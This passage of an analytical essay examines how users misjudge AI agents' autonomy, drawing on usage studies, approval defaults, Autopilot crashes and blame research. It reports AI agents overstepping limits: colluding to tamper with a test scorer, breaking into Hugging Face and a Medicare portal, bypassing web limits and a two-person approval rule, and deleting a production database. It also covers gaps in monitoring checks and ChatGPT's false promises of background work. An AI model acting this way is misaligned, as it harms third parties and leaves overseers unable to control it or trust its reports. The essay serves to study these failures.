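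The scores are useful only for comparing actions, because Anthropic did not define what each number meant. They also don't quite measure whether a person is absent, since an agent following a detailed script all night with nobody watching could score low.

In the same data, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop. Some human involvement appeared in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected a person who was not there. Claude also could not determine whether the people it detected had read what they approved.

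The study is also limited to one company's models from late 2025 to early 2026. Anthropic could not link API calls into whole sessions, see later customer reviews, or always distinguish real actions from tests. Privacy rules prevented its researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. The study's strongest findings come from Claude Code, whose users mostly write software and can test the result, so these findings may not hold for agents that do legal or medical work.

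The body of the study states that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a blog post about the study, instead reports that Claude stops for clarification twice as often as humans interrupt it. The body of the study says that Claude's questions are more frequent than human interruptions but gives no ratio. The blog post's version makes Claude sound twice as cautious as its users, whereas the study's figure is about whether Claude asks more when a task is harder. Neither figure shows that Claude asks at the right moments, as Anthropic acknowledges.

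### Inattention or active monitoring

Automatic approval may be rising because people stop paying attention, in which case turning the prompts off changes little, since they were already approving actions without checking them. In the February study, Anthropic favours a different explanation, that people shift their attention from individual actions to the work as a whole and step in when something goes wrong.

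| Situation | If people stop paying attention | If they monitor actively |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful action begins with the prompts off | Users rarely notice in time | Experienced users usually stop it |
| Users interrupt the agent | Mostly for convenience or because it is slow | Mostly because of mistakes and risky steps |
| Users gain experience | They catch fewer problems | They catch at least as many, with fewer prompts |

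The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns fits active monitoring, but it has other explanations. Experienced users may give Claude harder tasks that need more input, as Anthropic notes. They also have more need to interrupt, because they approve fewer steps individually and so get fewer prompts at which to redirect the agent.

In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason for interrupting Claude was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People evidently monitor agents mainly to get the result they want. Someone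 who notices that an agent is building the wrong feature may still miss that it has copied a password into a public file.

Anthropic's later study *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) helps to explain this pattern. It analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to attribute each meaningful decision to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Each instruction set off about ten actions on average, and experts' instructions set off more than twice as many as novices'. These findings fit the 39% rejection rate for plans. Users are right to feel involved, because they make most of the decisions about what the agent works on, but they are wrong if they think this involvement extends to each command.

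In surveys, some users say they supervise their agents, some say they leave them largely unmonitored, and some say they do both. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, 52.3% said they check the result at the end, and 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. One interviewee described "just cross[ing] my fingers". Those who check at the end may rely on the agent's own summary, which can be inaccurate.

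Even an attentive user cannot always intervene in time. A command can delete a folder in less than a second, so watching helps only if the user can undo the damage or the agent announces the step before taking it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people often cannot keep up when observing agents in real time. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, an interviewee who ran several agents at once said it was impossible to perceive what each was doing.

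*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says, more hopefully, that oversight "shifts in form, rather than disappears", but it bases this on Anthropic's usage data, so it is not independent support. The evidence that people are inattentive to approval prompts is stronger, because the experiment with the testers measured what people caught. For active monitoring, researchers have counted interruptions but have not shown that they prevent harm. They could repeat the experiment with the prompts turned off, have the agent begin a visibly wrong but harmless action, and record how many experienced users stop it in time.

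### Why turn length is not comparable with METR's estimate

Anthropic's study cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. The median turn lasts only 45 seconds, which seems to show that people use a tiny fraction of the autonomy available to them.

The five hours measure difficulty, however. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, has the AI attempt the same tasks, and finds the task length at which it is likely to succeed half the time. How long the AI takes does not affect the result. If an expert needs five hours for a job and an agent finishes it in 20 minutes, METR would count a five-hour task and Anthropic a 20-minute turn, although the agent did the whole job alone.

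METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its estimate is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. A 2026 METR note on the limitations of the original research, by one of its main authors, repeats the point. The note gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It adds that a five-hour estimate doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task, because some work is worth delegating only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR's tasks are also self-contained, and nobody interrupts the agent or answers its questions.

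Anthropic concludes that the two measures together suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle. The measures cannot support that conclusion because, as Anthropic itself warns, they are not directly comparable.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks gave unreliable estimates above 16 hours. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

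### Could agents handle more autonomy than they are given?

Anthropic calls the supposed gap between what models can handle and what people let them do a "deployment overhang". It has a commercial interest in concluding that this gap exists, because it sells agents and benefits when customers give them longer jobs. In August, it promoted auto mode partly by reporting that users at business customers who had adopted it produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This interest is a reason to check what the usage data can support, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

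Anthropic points out that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. This suggests that something besides the models was changing, such as users' trust or the tasks they chose. The growth shows that people let the agent run for longer, but not that the longer runs went well.

Results from Anthropic's staff are more relevant because they include outcomes. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and Anthropic released new models during those months. Interventions may have fallen because the new models could work more independently, in which case the old ones were already working as independently as they could.

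A high average success rate can also hide rare but serious failures. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents took more initiative than the user intended. One agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, and another tried to alter a production database. The claim is therefore plausible for coding work that people can test and undo, which is most of what Anthropic observed. Researchers could test whether it holds more widely by running the assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues proposed on other kinds of work.

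### When a changed default makes a correct belief false

Until August 2026, Claude Code users who had never changed the settings could correctly assume that it asked before running most commands or changing files. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check approves most actions that would have needed the user's approval and blocks those it classifies as too risky. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most other Claude apps on these plans, starting the following week. It promised to email administrators of Enterprise accounts before changing their default.

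A user who still expects to be asked for approval now underestimates the agent's autonomy, though that expectation was correct on August 13. Anthropic shows an in-product notice to people who never chose a default, but someone who has learned to click through prompts may click through the notice too. People who had chosen a different default may see a one-time offer to switch.

The change to auto mode removed most approval prompts. For users who had approved everything unread, this affected how autonomous the agent looked more than what it did alone, because the prompts had given a false impression of human control. For the minority who read each request, the agent immediately became much more autonomous. Anthropic had written that auto mode could be a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. Auto mode's check missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which Claude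 had gone further than its user wanted.

Other companies have made similar changes. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, the agent in version 2.0 of the code editor can run commands automatically inside a sandbox, and users who want to approve each command must select "Ask Every Time". *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Cursor developers Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often. Codex users can choose OpenAI's automated reviewer, which cuts stops for human approval by a factor of about 200. In the forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer who had seen the reviewer in a usage report but didn't know what it did asked which actions triggered it and whether it could be disabled.

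People can also be wrong because they expect one AI application to ask before deleting data, as another does. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined applications connected to outside tools that can take destructive actions, such as deleting data. Either the application or the tool can require a person's approval, but each may leave this to the other. In 60.7% of all possible pairings of the sampled tools with 25 applications, the default settings enforced no human approval. This figure doesn't account for how often people use each pairing, so it isn't the share of deletions that happen without a prompt.

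Occasional approval prompts may mislead users more than no prompts at all. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If the check misclassifies a risky action as safe, the action runs without a prompt. But a user who sees a prompt after repeated blocks could reasonably conclude that Claude always asks before doing something risky.

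## What the misjudgments cost in each direction

Suppose an agent is about to merge a company's customer records and has a 2% chance of making a mistake that would cost $10,000. The expected loss is 2% of $10,000, or $200. Paying someone $50 to watch the agent is worthwhile if that person would catch the mistake.

Suppose a user wrongly thinks that the agent always asks first. They put the chance of a mistake at 0.1%, expect a loss of $10, and stop watching, which saves $50. That choice makes sense given their estimate, but the true chance is 2% and the expected loss is $200, so the false belief costs them an average of $150 per job. A user who made the opposite mistake, putting a true 0.1% chance at 2%, would waste $40 by spending $50 to avoid an expected loss of $10.

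Some false beliefs cost nothing because they don't change what the user does. Supervision breaks even at a 0.5% chance, so a user who estimates the chance at 1% when it is really 2% still watches the agent. The quality of the supervision matters too. In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, 13.6% refused a dangerous command. A supervisor who caught mistakes at that rate would save only about $27 of the $200, so the company would do better to limit what the agent can change.

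### How opposite errors can have the same effect

The user in the example underestimates the agent's autonomy because they expect an approval prompt that never comes. Someone who overestimates how much an agent can reliably handle also stops watching. The effect of a misjudgment therefore depends on which kind of autonomy it concerns.

| What the person misjudges | If they overestimate it | If they underestimate it |
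|---|---|---|
| How much the settings let the agent do alone | They guard against actions it would have asked about, or wait for work it has left to them | They don't watch, because they expect it to ask |
| How much it can do alone and get right | They stop checking work that needs checking | They check work that was already right |

Ines, the analyst who went to a meeting while the research agent waited for her to do her share of the work, overestimated what the settings permitted. Her error wasted time but put nothing at risk. The serious errors in the table are the two that leave an agent unsupervised when it needs supervision, one an overestimate and the other an underestimate.

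### Crashes with partial automation

Crashes of level 2 cars provide the best official evidence of the harm that overestimating a system's autonomy can cause. Investigators can usually reconstruct what the car did from its stored data, but they often have to infer what the driver believed.

In May 2016, a Tesla driver died near Williston, Florida, after a lorry turned across his car's path and neither he nor Autopilot braked. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2017 report that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise crossing traffic. It also found that the driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

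The NTSB concluded from this pattern that the car's driver had relied too much on the automation and did not understand its limits. It also faulted the lorry driver for failing to give way, and Autopilot's design for letting the car's driver disengage for so long. The 25 seconds are good evidence that he relied on the automation but weaker evidence that he misunderstood its limits, since a driver can know that a car may miss something and still take the risk.

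A crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 shows that people can rely too much on a system even when they know it can fail. Autopilot steered a Tesla out of its lane and into a motorway barrier, killing the driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone. He had told his wife that the car had previously veered towards the same barrier, so he knew Autopilot could fail there. The NTSB again cited overreliance, along with the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver, but overreliance can come from habit or boredom as well as ignorance.

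In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her companion. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone, and he testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible. In August 2025, a federal jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla contested the verdict.

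His testimony is rare direct evidence of what a driver believed, though he gave it years later and had reason to share the blame. He thought of Autopilot as a safety net, which is a more modest belief than "the car drives itself", and a driver could hold it while accepting that supervision was his job.

Criminal cases may never address what the user believed about the system. In 2019, a California driver's Tesla left a motorway on Autopilot, ran a red light and killed two people. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter, and the court sentenced him to probation without having to determine what he had thought the car would do.

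The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, conducted the largest official review. It examined 956 reported crashes before closing its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. In 211 of them, which killed fourteen people, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. NHTSA described a critical gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

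The drivers in the 211 crashes did not respond in time, but it is unclear how many of them misunderstood the system, because inattentive people also crash cars with no automation. To calculate how much false beliefs added to the risk, researchers would need to compare drivers who understood Autopilot with drivers who did not, over similar distances on similar roads. The driver surveys measured beliefs but did not link them to crashes.

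The mechanism probably carries over from driving to AI agents, since people can stop checking any system that usually works, but the size of the harm does not. A driver who looks away can die within seconds, whereas someone who stops reading an agent's reports may have days to notice a mistake, or may never notice it.

### When agents did more than their operators expected

In 2026, several AI developers found that their agents had acted unexpectedly. In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity skills test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

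About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, helped one another cheat on the test through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, their most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

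*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (iTnews) cites unnamed people who say OpenAI did not notice the hack until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been told. The article puts the delay at a week. There had been earlier signs. OpenAI said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year. Some employees had known about the wiki takeover for weeks, but OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story.

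A single AI agent caused an international incident in Australia. The agent, an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

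| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
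| September 15 | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. Much of the damage was therefore to trust. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response. The prime minister complained mainly about the delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

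Anthropic described milder cases on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, bypassed limits on its web tool, and run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

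### False belief or failed security

The developers knew that all of these agents had worked without a person's involvement, because they had set up the runs that way. They were surprised by what the agents could reach or would do to finish a task. Asking whether people would have acted differently if they had known the truth can help show whether a false belief contributed.

The clearest false belief appears in a separate group of incidents at Anthropic. In four cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. If Anthropic's staff had known about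 the connection, they would presumably have cut it or changed the test.

That belief was about the agent's agency, not its autonomy, and it lasted a long time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that one of the four incidents happened in January but was discovered only in August. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

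Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) knew that Claude Mythos 5 had internet access during testing, because it had deliberately switched it on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model still took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. AISI's misjudgment, if it made one, was about how the model would use that access. It has since stopped enabling internet access as standard.

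The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. The sandboxes failed as a security measure when agents in separate ones communicated and then reached another company. A false belief may also have contributed, if OpenAI's staff watched too little because they trusted the sandboxes. Or they may have known the risk and not done enough about it. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards out of the investigation.

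In the Medicare case, the portal had a vulnerability, and OpenAI found the breach only through a later review of billions of runs. Whoever asked for the research on medical spending probably also expected, wrongly, that the agent would report finding nothing if the data wasn't public. The same expectation appears in Anthropic's October cases. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a Korean developers' forum summary of Anthropic's report, says that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it mostly worked around the restriction where it should have stopped. Anthropic thought that clearer statements of what was allowed might have prevented some of the failures.

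Ordinary users are more likely to share this last mistake than any of the others. They don't run cybersecurity tests, but they give agents vague tasks and assume that an agent will come back to them when it hits an obstacle. They mostly use released models with safeguards, so the 21% doesn't measure how often their agents would overstep.

Some deployed agents have overstepped in the same way. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a founder's production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. It also describes how Amazon's agent Kiro, while fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The engineer's team may have thought the rule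 would constrain the agent as it constrained them.

Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. They coded an incident as low autonomy if a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and as high autonomy if the agent took the lead. All 12 kinds occurred at both levels. The high-autonomy incidents included irreversible actions and harm to people who had never used the agent.

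Wang and colleagues use the term "boundary violation" for failures in which an agent acted beyond what its users understood they had delegated, which comes close to underestimated autonomy. But they coded people's actual roles rather than their beliefs, so their collection can't show how often a misjudgment caused the harm. The collection is also incomplete. When they checked a random tenth of the records their search had passed over, 8.2% qualified, which implies that they missed more than 200 incidents.

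### The cost of needless supervision

People who supervise an agent more than it needs lose time, and the agent does less than it could. These losses are hard to notice because each unnecessary check seems prudent, and people don't file incident reports about tasks they never delegated.

In OpenAI's sample of Codex actions, 720 would have required a developer's approval, and the automated reviewer rejected seven of them. If each approval takes a minute of a developer's time, worth $1, and the developer catches all seven bad actions, the company pays about $103 for each one stopped. If the developer catches only 13.6% of bad requests, the cost rises to about $756 each. Whether this is worth paying depends on the harm prevented, which could range from deleted databases to a few stray files. The estimate leaves out the time developers need to return to what they were doing.

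Supervision is needless only if the risk was too low beforehand to justify it, and the user seldom knows that risk. The fact that nothing was wrong with the other 713 requests therefore doesn't show that those approvals were needless.

Companies that sell agents have published most of the figures on time saved. Anthropic, for example, reported a 25% rise in pull requests among businesses that adopted auto mode. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites an independent measurement, METR's randomised trial of experienced open-source developers. The developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them time.

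The trial used tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than today's, so the 19% figure is out of date. It also didn't separate the time spent on checking from other causes of delay, or compare more supervision with less. It still shows that people can believe a tool is saving them time when it is slowing them down. A user who says that approving every step takes almost no time, or that it badly disrupts their work, may be just as mistaken.

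Surveys of unused AI tools are weaker evidence still. Qi and Wang mention two, produced by the software companies WalkMe and GoTo. In one, 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools in the previous month to do a task by hand. In the other, 86% said they were not using such tools to their full potential. Workers may do a task by hand because they underestimate the tool, because it failed when they tried it, or because they enjoy the work. No study has yet measured how much output people lose by underestimating an agent's autonomy. An experiment could give two groups the same agent, tell only one group accurately what it can do unattended, and compare the finished work.

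### Blaming the person beside the machine

People who misjudge an AI system's autonomy can also blame the wrong party. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 English speakers. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a colleague. In some versions, the participant was that employee. The bank then found that the team had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but participants did not learn which member had caused it.

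Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (all on the teammate) to 100 (all on the employee). In every comparison, they held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI.

| Experiment | Participants | Employee | AI teammate | Human teammate | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Participant | 47.81 | 40.81 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Someone else | 64.59 | 51.42 | 0.71 |
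| 2, minor harm | As above | Someone else | 64.96 | 53.83 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Participant | 58.85 | 48.49 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 601 in both versions | Someone else | 64.10 | 55.08 | 0.40 |
| 4 | As above | Participant | 55.64 | 45.30 | 0.46 |

(For the second experiment, the paper also prints an average of 65.59 in place of 64.59. The lower figure fits its reported effect size.)

In the first experiment, participants with an AI teammate shifted less responsibility to the AI than others shifted to a human colleague. This doesn't mean that people always blame themselves before an AI, since those participants put slightly less than half of the responsibility on themselves. Earlier research cited by Nyilasy and colleagues found that people readily blame an AI when it fails, usually where the AI and the person did not work as a team.

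Perceived autonomy seems to explain part of the effect. In the second experiment, participants also rated the two team members' relative autonomy on sliders. The employee scored about 70 when paired with an AI and 53 when paired with a colleague. Statistically, this difference accounted for 5.33 points of the 12.15-point average effect on responsibility, or 44%. In the fourth experiment, participants attributed less mind to the AI than to a colleague, but this did not explain whom they held responsible, so they apparently gave more weight to how free the AI was to act than to what it could think.

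This explanation is less certain than the effect itself. Nyilasy and colleagues measured perceived autonomy but did not vary it, and participants rated it after assigning responsibility. Some may have blamed the employee and then rated the AI as less autonomous to justify that. All the scenarios involved an imaginary bank, and the researchers did not preregister the studies. The scenarios also didn't specify how autonomous the AI was, so there is no basis for calling the ratings wrong. The same ratings would be wrong for an agent that had approved loans all night while the employee slept.

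In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people blame an employee for what an automated system did, though the employee had little control over it. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision to protect the people inside, and a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it by putting the blame on the nearest person. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a confusing situation. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to how automation had shaped their skills and their task.

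A later case fits the idea only partly. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It also found that the test driver had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had supervised its test drivers poorly and done too little to keep them from growing complacent. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

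She bore all the criminal responsibility for a failure that the NTSB attributed to her and, in part, to her employer. But she could have braked, and watching the road was her job, so she had more control than Elish's definition suggests. An office worker who approves an agent's actions may have less control. If the approval prompt reads "run setup.py" and the script deletes a client's files, the log will contain the worker's approval, and a manager who thinks the agent does nothing without permission will have an obvious person to blame.

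### Blaming the machine itself

A company can try to shift blame the other way by treating its software as an independent actor. Air Canada did something close to this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. He bought full-price tickets, applied, and learned that the airline did not give the reduction after travel.

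Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

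Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision does not show whether the software composed the answer or staff had written it in advance. The tribunal did not need to know, because who must legally pay for a system's mistakes is a separate question from how much the system does alone. A company that leaves a chatbot unattended arguably has more reason to answer for its mistakes, since nobody else could have corrected them.

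The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned false information rather than an action such as a purchase or deletion. The same argument came up again after the Hugging Face break-in. One expert quoted by Scimex (2026), a service that collects scientists' comments for journalists, warned that institutions must not use "The AI went rogue" to shift responsibility.

Exaggerating an AI's independence tends to shift blame away from the company that deployed it, while understating it tends to shift blame onto the employee working with it. A company could do both by advertising an agent to customers as autonomous, then pointing to the employee's approvals after an accident.

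### Why the costs have no general ranking

Qi and Wang compare the two directions with a mathematical model. It concerns capability rather than autonomy, but it applies to anyone deciding how much of an AI's work to check. A worker has *C* hours. Each project takes a fixed time *t*₀ to set up and a further time *t* to review. The chance that a project succeeds is

p = 1 − e^(−a − t)

where *a* measures how capable the AI is. The worker can complete C ÷ (t + t₀) projects, and chooses the review time that seems likely to produce the most successes. Someone who overestimates *a* reviews too little, and someone who underestimates it reviews too much and finishes fewer projects.

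With 100 hours, a set-up time of one hour, and an AI that succeeds alone 33% of the time (*a* = 0.4), the results for three workers are as follows.

| Worker's belief about the AI's success rate alone | Review per project | Projects | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (correct) | 0.53 hours | 65.5 | 39.6 | 25.9 |
| 50% (too high) | None | 100 | 33.0 | 67.0 |
| 10% (too low) | 1 hour | 50 | 37.7 | 12.4 |

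The overconfident worker loses 6.6 successes and the overcautious one only 1.9, although the overcautious worker's belief is further from the truth. Qi and Wang find a similar asymmetry more generally. If workers overestimate an AI, a more capable version can make their results worse over some range, because they cut back on review faster than the AI improves. If they underestimate it, a better AI still helps, but less than it should.

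This does not settle which error is worse. A worker who put the AI's success rate at 39%, only slightly too high, would achieve 39.1 successes, more than the overcautious worker. In the model, a failed project also wastes only the hours spent on it. If each failure did half as much damage as a success did good, the cautious worker would do more net good than even the worker with the correct belief, who planned without considering that damage.

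A change in the stakes can also reverse which misjudgment costs more. In the example of the customer records, underestimating the risk cost $150 and overestimating it cost $40. If a mistake costs $500 instead of $10,000, the true expected loss is $10. The user who stops watching is then right to stop, despite wrongly believing that the agent asks first, and the user who watches wastes $40 on every job. Caution is probably the more expensive habit with an agent that sorts holiday photographs and keeps the originals, but probably not with one that can transfer money.

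Nobody knows how often people make each error. Crashes and break-ins leave official records, but there are no comparable records of work that people checked unnecessarily or never gave to an agent. A total based on the available evidence would therefore count overconfidence more completely than overcaution.

The losses also fall on different people. A developer who turns off approval prompts saves their own time, while a mistake may harm customers who never chose to use the agent. The staff at Services Australia who worked overnight to investigate the portal had no part in deciding how closely OpenAI watched its agents. Comparing their losses with the time someone else saved requires judging how much each person's losses should count, and measuring autonomy better would not settle that.

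## What an AI should say about its own autonomy

People can ask an AI system how independently it works, which they can't do with most machines. Its answer can prevent or cause some of the losses described in the previous section, depending on whether it is correct. In one common wrong answer, a chatbot promises to keep working on a task and return with the result, although nothing will run after its reply.

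### Promises of background work

TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this* describes how the site's AI editor gave ChatGPT nine photographs of printed tables, with roughly 250 entries, to turn into a spreadsheet. ChatGPT recommended building it in stages and promised a download link in its next message. An hour later, nothing had arrived. When the editor asked how much longer it would take, ChatGPT answered "About 2–3 hours". The next day there was still no spreadsheet, and ChatGPT replied that it couldn't work in the background once its turn had ended. The only method that worked was to have it transcribe one page at a time.

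OpenAI (2025) explains how a turn works in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. An application sends the model a conversation, a list of messages. The model generates a new message, which may call a tool such as a web browser. If it does, the software adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. This repeats until the model marks a message as the end of its turn, which returns control to the application.

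After the model finishes a reply, a plain chatbot application waits for the user. If the reply promised to finish a task in three hours, no process is left running that could do the work.

It is less clear why models generate such promises. They learn from human writing, in which people who accept a long job often promise to report back, so a promise fits the conversation even when the software can't keep it. The TechRadar editor suspects that ChatGPT's tendency to be helpful keeps it from refusing. Both explanations are plausible, but the published accounts of the problem don't test either.

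ChatGPT's correction was also partly wrong. It told the editor that asking how long the job would take had "paused the build", but there was no build.

Users on OpenAI's forum, including Andrew in *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, had reported the same problem earlier. One recommended asking "How's it going?", which can work because any new message starts a new turn, in which the model may do some of the job. If the result then appears, the user may conclude that ChatGPT had been working all along. Another user tried asking for two days and got only more promises. A third, who relied on ChatGPT because of memory problems, sometimes noticed weeks later that a promised product had never come.

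These accounts come from one journalist and a few forum users, so they can't show how often the failure happens. The forum thread is also about GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

### Why a blanket denial is also wrong

If a developer trained a model to say that it never works in the background, the statement would be true in a plain chatbot but false in a growing number of other products.

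Software can continue after the user leaves in at least three ways. The simplest is a long turn that doesn't need an open connection. With OpenAI's background mode, a developer's application can start a request, check later whether it is queued, in progress or finished, and cancel it. Software can also start a new turn later, as Codex does with scheduled tasks. In its July 2026 release notes, OpenAI told Codex users to update any of these tasks that relied on two models it was about to retire. Finally, a model can hand parts of a job to other agents, as OpenAI allows with GPT-6.1 Sol.

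Developers can also build agents with sessions that continue work across turns, using a service that OpenAI released in a test version in September 2026. If such an agent told a user "I can't do anything after this reply," the user might underestimate its autonomy and go home while it was still editing files.

The same model can run in all of these products. A developer turns on background mode with a setting in the request that is separate from the model's input text, so the model may have no evidence of whether the user is waiting for the answer.

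### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI published the newest Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The spec is organised around five values, including honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

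In the October 2025 version, before either update, OpenAI had already told the model to be explicit when it cannot fulfil an instruction and then follow the remaining instructions. ChatGPT didn't follow this rule with the TechRadar editor. It should have said at the start that it couldn't work on the tables for hours, and offered to transcribe the first page.

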